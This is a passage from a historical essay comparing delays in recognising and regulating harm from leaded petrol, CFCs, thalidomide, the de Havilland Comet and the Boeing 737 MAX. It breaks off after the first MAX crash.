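The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limits on petrol lead for health reasons in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that David Hanson, the official in charge, struggled to find scientists willing to support the limits in public, because few studies yet backed him. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act of 1970 let it take prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. It issued its rule in 1973, the manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court narrowly upheld the rule in 1976. The decision reversed Kehoe's rule in American law, at least for air pollution.

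The agency also had an engineering reason to act, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers planned to use to clean exhaust gases and meet new limits on smog. From 1974 American petrol stations had to offer unleaded fuel, and each new car with a converter reduced the demand for lead. GM, whose laboratory had created leaded petrol, had sold its share of the lead business in 1962 and was among the companies that chose the converter. Without smog and the converter, the health case against lead would probably have taken longer to get it out of petrol.

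A national health survey happened to be testing blood from nearly ten thousand Americans between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead used in petrol fell by about half. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, or 37 per cent, and that the two declines followed each other closely. Caltech rounds this up to nearly 50 per cent in an account of Patterson's career. Food canners were also using less lead solder, so petrol may not account for all of the fall in blood lead, but Annest and colleagues could find no other change large enough to explain most of it.

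This was better evidence than anyone had before the use of lead in petrol fell. The country had no unexposed group, but once use fell, researchers could compare Americans with themselves a few years earlier. When a product reaches everyone, reducing its use may be the only practical way to measure its effects.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six points. The researchers estimated blood lead for each year of birth, used a curve from earlier studies of children to convert it into lost IQ points, and multiplied by the number of people.

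The total is less precise than it looks. Nobody had surveyed blood lead nationally before 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans had bought. The curve comes from observational studies, which cannot entirely separate the effects of lead from those of poverty and other disadvantages. Blood lead also includes lead from paint, pipes and food, so petrol did not cause the whole loss. The estimate suggests that the loss was large and widespread, and worst among people who were small children in the 1960s and 1970s.

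The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The industry kept defending it elsewhere. In 1995 the British lead-additive manufacturer Associated Octel described lead as a naturally occurring toxin, like alcohol, sugar and salt, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium's collection of arguments used against regulation. In 2010 Octel's successor company pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia, partly to keep the additive in use there. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

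### A prediction about spray cans

In the early decades of CFC use, there was no body of warnings to ignore. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. The amount was close to everything industry had ever produced, which meant almost none of it was breaking down. Lovelock thought at the time that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

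Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked where the gases would eventually go. They concluded in 1974 that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The main reactions are short:

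- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Molina and Rowland had not observed any loss of ozone, but chemists could test their theory by measuring each reaction in a laboratory and sending balloons into the stratosphere to look for the chlorine compounds it predicted. Henderson's warning about lead had also been correct, but it gave other scientists no similar set of claims to check.

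American consumers began to avoid CFC spray cans within a year or two, and some companies stopped using the gases before the law required it. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Sprays were an easy place to start, because a pump or a different gas would do the same job.

Progress on CFCs then stalled. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. The estimate fell as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions, and by 1984, just before the ozone hole became known, it was only 2 to 4 per cent. This made the case for action look weaker. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, and worldwide use of CFCs for refrigeration, foams and cleaning electronics continued to grow.

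### The ozone hole and the satellite

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley Bay station since 1957. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. Nobody had predicted such a steep loss. It is so steep because chlorine reacts on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, then destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

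An American satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. According to later accounts by members of the NASA team, its software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever seen values that low, but it kept them. The popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw those readings away is mostly wrong. In 1984 the scientists noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica and compared them with data from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 units but later turned out to be wrong. The team was still preparing to present its data when the British paper appeared.

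The software delayed the discovery somewhat, and a faulty check delayed it further. But because NASA had kept the suspect readings, it could later map the hole's growth year by year, and it confirmed the British result in 1986. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also reported unusually low Antarctic ozone at a conference in 1984, though few people saw the importance of his report. Because several independent groups were measuring Antarctic ozone, one group's mistake could not delay the discovery for long.

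### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a little over two years after the British paper. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. When they signed, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole. Research aircraft were flying through it that month, and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was highest.

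DuPont had followed a version of Kehoe's rule. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In early March 1988 it told three senators that the evidence was still insufficient. Later that month an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production. A promise to stop once someone proved harm worked better for CFCs than for lead because public agencies paid for much of the research.

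Halving CFC production would not have saved the ozone layer, since chlorine would have kept accumulating. The Montreal Protocol worked because its members could tighten it. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and members can then speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new one. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company could not easily escape the rules by moving.

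The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. At a meeting in Rwanda in November 2026, members agreed on a further US$695 million for developing countries over three years. Monitoring still matters. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. At the Rwanda meeting, however, governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

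*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model to estimate what the treaty had prevented, assuming that production would otherwise have grown by about 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, by 2065 nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone, the hole lasts all year, and people in a city such as Washington burn after about five minutes in the summer sun.

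In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays constant until about 2053, then drops to almost nothing within five years because the air there becomes cold enough for the chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole. Someone monitoring only that part of the atmosphere would have had decades of reassuring data. The simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, though, since people would hardly have kept increasing CFC production for eighty years while the damage mounted.

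### Why the response to CFCs was faster

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | about 1930 |
| First prominent warning of wider harm | 1925 | 1974 |
| Measurements that changed the debate | 1965 | 1985 |
| First national limits in the US | 1973 | 1978 |
| End of main uses or production in the US | 1996 | 1996 |
| End in the last countries | 2021 | 2010 |

Americans used the two products for nearly the same length of time, and the final US deadlines for both fell on 1 January 1996. But leaded petrol stayed on the American market for 71 years after the first prominent warning, compared with 22 years for CFCs.

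Part of this gap depends on what counts as evidence. Henderson had a good argument in 1925 but no measurements of harm to the public. If the first real evidence about lead is Patterson's 1965 paper, the feedback delays were about equal, at 42 years for lead and 44 for CFCs. The American response delay for lead then shrinks to 31 years, still longer than for CFCs. But the industry was partly responsible for the long wait for evidence about lead, since Kehoe's laboratory had the money and access to look for it decades earlier.

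How much the producers stood to lose explains the faster response to CFCs better than some common explanations, such as the number of producers or the availability of substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell their replacements at a higher price. The main American lead company made most of its money from the petrol additive tetraethyl lead and had nothing comparable to sell in its place. CFCs had few producers, which made negotiation easier, but only a handful of companies made tetraethyl lead. Substitutes for CFCs existed or were within reach, but so were alternatives to lead, including alcohol and better refining.

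It probably mattered most that the ozone research was independent. University chemists proposed the theory, government agencies tested it, and a British polar station found the hole, so no company could have stopped all of them. The harm was also easier to grasp. Anyone could see the hole on a satellite map, and people already feared skin cancer, whereas the loss of a few IQ points to lead was easy to overlook, as everyday malnutrition is in India.

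Luck also played a part. Severe damage appeared over the Antarctic while losses over populated areas were still small, which gave the world an early warning. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have built similar products around bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. In that case, he argued, the world might have faced a year-round ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who studied the ozone layer, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

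The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 acted on a theory with strong but incomplete support. Anyone who does the same will sometimes act on a false alarm and bear the losses. The signatories limited this risk by starting with a partial cut in CFCs and arranging to review the evidence.

### Damage that continues after the halt

CFCs stay in the air so long that ending production did not end the damage. If emissions of CFC-12, once the most common refrigerant, stopped completely, about 60 per cent of the gas in the atmosphere would still be there fifty years later. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also still leak CFCs. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole formed.

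The official assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic hole would then close almost eighty years after the treaty. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026 and may change these dates. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, already puts the hole's closure in the 2070s.

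Exemptions may also slow the recovery. The treaty allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and only about 0.5 per cent of the chemicals to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals escape. If this continues, it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

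The ozone layer is recovering so slowly that a single year's ozone hole can give the wrong idea of how well the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps to track ozone, the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusual winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA quotes an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

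Manufacturers replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. This was the same kind of mistake as replacing arsenic with DDT, but a treaty on CFCs was already in place, and in 2016 its members extended it to cut HFCs as well.

The ozone layer can repair itself once the chlorine has gone, although this does not undo the skin cancers caused by the extra ultraviolet light. Lead's effects on a child's developing brain are largely permanent. Adults who grew up with leaded petrol still carry some of the lead in their bones, and it can return to the blood in pregnancy or old age. Lead also does not break down in soil, so a child playing beside an old main road today can swallow lead that cars emitted before her parents were born.

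## Thalidomide: a drug withdrawn quickly, after irreversible harm

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, left thousands of children with missing or shortened arms and legs. This harm was obvious, whereas leaded petrol lowered children's intelligence by too little for any parent to notice. Thalidomide still stayed on the market for four years, because for most of that time nobody knew what was causing the deformities. After a doctor told the manufacturer about the link, the company withdrew the drug from the German market within twelve days.

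### A sleeping pill that did not kill mice

Many sleeping pills of the 1950s could kill people who took too many. Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run German company, thought an overdose of its sleeping pill, thalidomide, could not be fatal. In its tests, 300 milligrams of a barbiturate per kilogram of body weight killed half the mice, while more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram killed none.

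*The History of Thalidomide*, a chapter that defends the use of animals in medical research, points out that thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, so the mice probably absorbed very little of it. Grünenthal's researchers had not measured how much reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and found it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just started selling this kind of preparation for children.

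Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) treats the matter as unsettled. But the researcher who introduced another sedative, meprobamate, in 1954 had mated treated rats and examined their young. Grünenthal could have run such a test, though West German law did not require one.

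Grünenthal sold the drug without prescription as Contergan and recommended it in circulars to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists. By the winter of 1960, the company was earning more than a million marks a month from Contergan, almost half its turnover, according to Ruthenberg's *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016). The drug also relieved nausea, so many women took it for morning sickness.

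### The warning about nerve damage

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal about patients with tingling, giddiness and unusually cold hands and feet. In October, a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether Contergan could damage nerves, and Grünenthal replied that it had heard of no such side effects. In April 1960, its scientific director, Heinrich Mückter, wrote in an internal memo that reports were increasing and that the company must do everything to avoid a prescription requirement.

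Voss described his patients at a medical congress that month, and other neurologists reported similar cases. By the end of May 1961 doctors knew of at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal moved to make the drug prescription-only. The feedback delay for nerve damage was about eighteen months, and the company then took two more years to accept even this partial restriction.

If Grünenthal had withdrawn Contergan when the first reports of nerve damage arrived, it would have prevented most of the birth defects, even though nobody yet knew the drug could cause them. Requiring a prescription would probably have prevented far fewer. Sweden allowed thalidomide only on prescription from the start, and more than a hundred Swedish children were still born with the deformities.

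### Why the birth defects took so long to explain

The first known victim was born at Christmas 1956, before the drug's launch. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his pregnant wife. The girl had no ears, but nobody could have identified the cause from one such birth.

Thalidomide does most of its visible damage if a woman takes it between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation, and Vargesson cites reports that a single tablet can be enough. The baby is born roughly eight months after the dose, by which time the mother may have forgotten it. Thalidomide was also an unnamed ingredient in some medicines. When Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked one affected family which drugs had been taken during the pregnancy, they listed ten but did not mention Contergan.

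Few doctors saw enough cases to recognise a pattern. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 600, had the new type of deformity. A midwife who attended a hundred births a year would have seen about one case every six years. West Germany had no national register of birth defects, so nobody was adding the cases up. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist who had seen one affected child searched a Bavarian institution's records back to 1913 and found no similar case. He needed six years to establish that the child's mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide.

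Doctors noticed the harm sooner partly because the deformity was so unusual. About 1.5 per cent of babies have some congenital abnormality. If thalidomide had instead caused the same number of extra cases of a common defect, the overall rate in Hamburg would have risen from about 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, and doctors might have missed the increase for many more years.

By August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, had collected twenty cases, and Contergan appeared in five of the histories. He dropped the idea that the drug was responsible because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. Americans were in fact largely unexposed, which made them the comparison group that researchers on lead had lacked, but the false information made the absence of such births there look like evidence that the drug was harmless.

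The nerve damage led Lenz to the drug indirectly. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that a father told Lenz he suspected Contergan, having read that it could harm nerves. Lenz questioned more families, and Weicker rechecked his own cases, this time finding 34 in which the mother had taken the drug. On 15 November 1961 Lenz telephoned Mückter. A national newspaper reported Lenz's suspicions on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew Contergan the next day.

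The Australian obstetrician William McBride had made the connection five months earlier. He worked at a Sydney hospital with 4,000 births a year, and in five weeks from May 1961 he saw three babies with similar deformities. Thalidomide was the only drug in all three mothers' notes, and on 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. McBride also warned Distillers' representatives in Australia. The London office received his report on 21 November.

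### The children already affected at the withdrawal

Time reported that at the 1968 trial, Lenz showed a graph in which deformities rose in parallel with thalidomide sales, eight months later. So when Grünenthal withdrew the drug, nobody had yet seen the damage from the previous eight months of use. Ruthenberg writes that more than 900 new victims were registered in 1962.

If those children were all born that year, their mothers took the drug between about early May and late November 1961, which works out at roughly 130 children a month. At that rate, about 700 West German children were harmed in the five and a half months between the Sydney hospital's decision and the German withdrawal. The estimate is rough because children may have been registered well after birth, but it gives some idea of the harm done by not passing McBride's warning on outside Australia.

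Thalidomide damaged some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Many died young, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

Some experts still had doubts after the withdrawal. Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out in April 1962 that some women had taken thalidomide in pregnancy and had healthy babies. These women turned out to have taken it after the period when the embryo is sensitive to the drug. Warkany later said that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal. Some of the best evidence of lead's harm also came only after people used less of it.

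Thalidomide was easy to withdraw, even though Grünenthal lost its main product, because patients could switch to another sedative the next day. But the drug had already damaged children's limbs, and nobody could repair them.

### How Frances Kelsey held up the American application

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States on 12 September 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regarded the application as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey (Warsh, 2018). If the agency raised no objection within sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug.

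Kelsey and her colleagues found the evidence poor. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the team's chemist found mistakes in the translated German documents, and that the pharmacologist doubted the animal tests because animals absorb the drug badly. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports read like advertisements. On 10 November, just before the deadline, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day clock. She kept asking for better data over the next year.

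In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in four patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell blamed poor diet or a lack of vitamins, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). By May, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey*, she suspected that a drug that harmed adult nerves might harm an embryo even more. She had some reason to think so, because during the Second World War she had worked on experiments in which malaria drugs passed from pregnant rabbits to embryos that could not break them down. Merrell still hoped to be selling thalidomide by Christmas, but it gave up in March 1962.

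Kelsey's letter of November 1960 kept the drug off the American market for the year before Lenz identified the harm. For about the first half of that year, she had no particular concern about pregnancy. The law protected Americans by making the company show that its drug was safe, whereas Kehoe's rule on leaded petrol had left others to show harm. Requiring evidence before sale can therefore prevent a harm that nobody has thought of, though it also holds back useful drugs.

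But this delay worked because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. If every country had only waited, there would have been no German or Australian births to learn from, and the drug might have caused the same disaster later. A delay can protect everyone only if somebody uses the time for research. Somers began testing thalidomide on pregnant rabbits after the withdrawal, and published a report of the resulting limb deformities within five months.

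Thalidomide also harmed some children in the United States. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials. The doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. One of these doctors, the Ohio obstetrician Ray Nulsen, was the named author of a paper on thalidomide in late pregnancy, when it no longer deforms limbs, but Merrell's medical director had written it. Nulsen had evidently given the drug earlier in pregnancy as well, because he delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had deformities typical of thalidomide. The usual count of 17 affected children nationwide looks too low, given the number of cases in his practice alone.

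### What a drug trial can detect

The publicity helped pass a drug bill that was already before Congress. The 1962 amendments required companies to show that a drug was both safe and effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the FDA had not objected by a deadline. The amendments also generally required patients in trials to give informed consent. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but the new rules gave the FDA control over trials like Merrell's.

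Companies now test drugs on people in successive phases, much like the staged rollouts that AI companies later adopted for some models. Each phase's ability to detect rare harms depends mainly on how many people it includes. If a side effect affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So by what statisticians call the rule of three, if no case occurs among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

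| Phase | Main purpose | Typical number of people | Possible rate if no case occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a safe dose | 50 | up to 1 in 17 |
| 2 | Look for signs of benefit | 300 | up to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Compare with a placebo or another treatment | 3,000 | up to 1 in 1,000 |

A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 will therefore usually pass all three phases without a death.

The rule is most useful for harms that rarely happen without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they needed a comparison group to tell whether it was causing more.

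A very small trial would probably have been enough to reveal thalidomide's harm to babies, provided it included pregnant women. McBride estimated that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities. At that rate, a careful study of fourteen such pregnancies would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected baby, while a trial of 3,000 men could not have found any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients, and for how long.

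Most trials still leave out pregnant women, so regulators rely heavily on tests in pregnant animals. Mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits, which is why companies now test more than one species.

### Reporting side effects after approval

Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs after the disaster, and in 1964 the committee began asking doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards. The Yellow Card scheme, which still operates, can pick up reactions too rare for any trial to detect, but it cannot show how common they are because doctors report only some cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance warns against calculating frequencies from such reports.

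A scheme like this would probably have helped most with the nerve damage. Doctors suspected in 1959 that Contergan was causing it, but they reported their suspicions to a company that wanted to keep selling the drug without a prescription. The birth defects would have been harder to catch, because a doctor who doesn't suspect a drug has no reason to fill in a card. A register that counts every malformed baby, whatever the supposed cause, partly solves this problem.

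### The drug's return

In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide relieved a painful complication of leprosy. The World Health Organization then ran a trial in four countries, including India, between 1967 and 1970. *A history of thalidomide in India* reports that the researchers enrolled only men and limited each course of treatment to seven days, which reduced the risk of nerve damage. Thalidomide worked consistently better than aspirin.

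The FDA approved thalidomide for leprosy patients in 1998, under a programme that monitors women to make sure they are not pregnant during treatment. Doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug is as dangerous to embryos as it was in 1957, but doctors now know who must not take it and when, so a permanent ban would have denied it to patients who can use it safely.

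These controls can fail after the tablets leave the pharmacy. In Brazil, where leprosy is still common, some patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and women there have again given birth to children with the same deformities.

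## The Comet and the Boeing 737 MAX: what happens after the first crash

Airlines, manufacturers and governments learn of an airliner crash within hours, whereas doctors took years to connect thalidomide with the children it had injured. Even so, the de Havilland Comet crashed again in 1954 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, each within five months of a first disaster. After the first Comet crash, nobody could find the cause. Investigators had a good idea of the cause within days of the first MAX crash, but the American regulator thought instructions to pilots would be enough.

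### The loss off Elba and the return to service

On 2 May 1952, the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure than usual.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up at about 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services and formed a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that recommended aircraft for certificates of airworthiness.

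The navy had recovered little of the wreckage, so the committee listed possible causes of the crash, including gusts, faulty controls, cracks in the wing and a broken window. It thought an engine fire was the most likely. De Havilland then modified the fleet to guard against these possibilities. It also fitted steel plates around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no blade ever had.

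The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) reproduces the advice the minister received. The Air Registration Board's chairman wrote that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, admitted that nobody had found the cause and could not rule out a link with an earlier Comet accident, in which the aircraft broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953. Both boards still recommended that flights resume.

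Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later, on 8 April, another broke up near Naples, also while climbing from Rome, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once, and the minister withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness within days.

The court of inquiry blamed nobody for the return to service, pointing out that no country made a practice of grounding a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained accident. That is a fair point about the customs of the time, but the decision looks weak even on what people knew in March. The navy was still raising wreckage, so a longer wait would have produced more evidence, though it would also have cost BOAC money. The navy brought up the front of the fuselage on 3 April, five days before the second crash. By the end of August it had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft, far more than anyone had expected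 when the minister allowed Comets to fly again.

### Metal fatigue and the water tank

A paper clip survives one bend but snaps after a dozen. Other metal parts can also break under a repeated load, even if they could carry a larger steady one. Engineers call this metal fatigue. A small crack starts where the stress is highest and grows a little with each repetition. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions the part survives. The Comet's cabin stretched on each climb and relaxed on each descent, so the number of flights it had made mattered more than its age in years.

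After the Naples crash, the government gave the investigation to Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April he decided to test a whole cabin. His staff put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a specially built tank, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate a climb and released it to imitate a descent, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would only split when it failed. With air inside, it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

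The cabin split at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 flights counting those the aircraft had made before the test. Hall's staff then measured the stress near a similar corner and estimated that it reached about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge, roughly two-thirds of what would break the metal in a single pull. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal and did not show the higher stress at the edge.

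The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost near Naples 900, both far fewer than the 3,060 after which the test fuselage failed. At high stress, the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine or more, which makes the early failures less surprising. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still doubted that fatigue would have destroyed two aircraft so early, though he could not suggest another cause.

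Better evidence came from the sea in August, when Hall's team received a piece of cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had found. It had signs of fatigue beside a window for the radio aerials. Paint and scratches on other pieces showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still attached. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover, so the court said only that the same cause was "at least possible". The court left the storm as the explanation for the Calcutta crash.

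### Why the earlier tests misled the designers

De Havilland had already put part of a cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles, almost six times as many as the Farnborough cabin survived. It had also tested its cabin at twice normal pressure, although British rules required only one-third above normal. Like most experts, the company believed that a cabin that survived the test at twice normal pressure would not suffer from fatigue in service.

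In 1953, when regulators began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland pressurised the same test section about 16,000 more times before a crack at a window corner ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

The test at double pressure had made this cabin last longer than those in passenger service, none of which had gone through such a test. It had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots, so normal pressure afterwards pulled on them less. The stiff wall that closed the open end of the incomplete test section may also have changed the stresses around the nearby windows.

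De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that overloading a cabin might lengthen its life, but he thought the margin was too large for this to matter. The court considered that reasonable at the time. But after the Elba crash, the designers still trusted the test result of 18,000 cycles, and the committee's only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wing. If the company had never run the test, the committee might have suspected the cabin in January.

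The inquiry published its findings, so other manufacturers could use them. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes a 1956 British rule that required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used in strength tests. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, but four years passed before a Comet carried airline passengers again, and by then the company had lost its lead over Boeing and others.

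### How one sensor could push the MAX's nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines to save fuel, and mounted them further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some unusual manoeuvres the new engines tended to lift the nose. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

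MCAS depended on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two, but the software used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could raise it again with a switch, but if the false reading continued, MCAS began pushing again about five seconds later. The bad sensor also set off other alarms. The crew could stop the cycle by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, if they worked out what was happening in time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had not told airline crews that it existed.

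On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia met this fault. With help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and reached Jakarta. Their written report did not mention what they had done, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly. It crashed into the Java Sea the next morning, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

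The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient" supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is partly a political document. But Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's approval had followed the regulations, which is evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

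The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The Comet inquiry had considered a similar arrangement in 1954, under which de Havilland's inspectors checked the company's own work. Witnesses suggested that the inspectors should answer to the Air Registration Board instead, but the court rejected the idea because it thought manufacturers must remain responsible for quality.

### The estimate of fifteen more crashes

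Divers recovered the Lion Air flight data recorder within three days. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor but did not mention MCAS.

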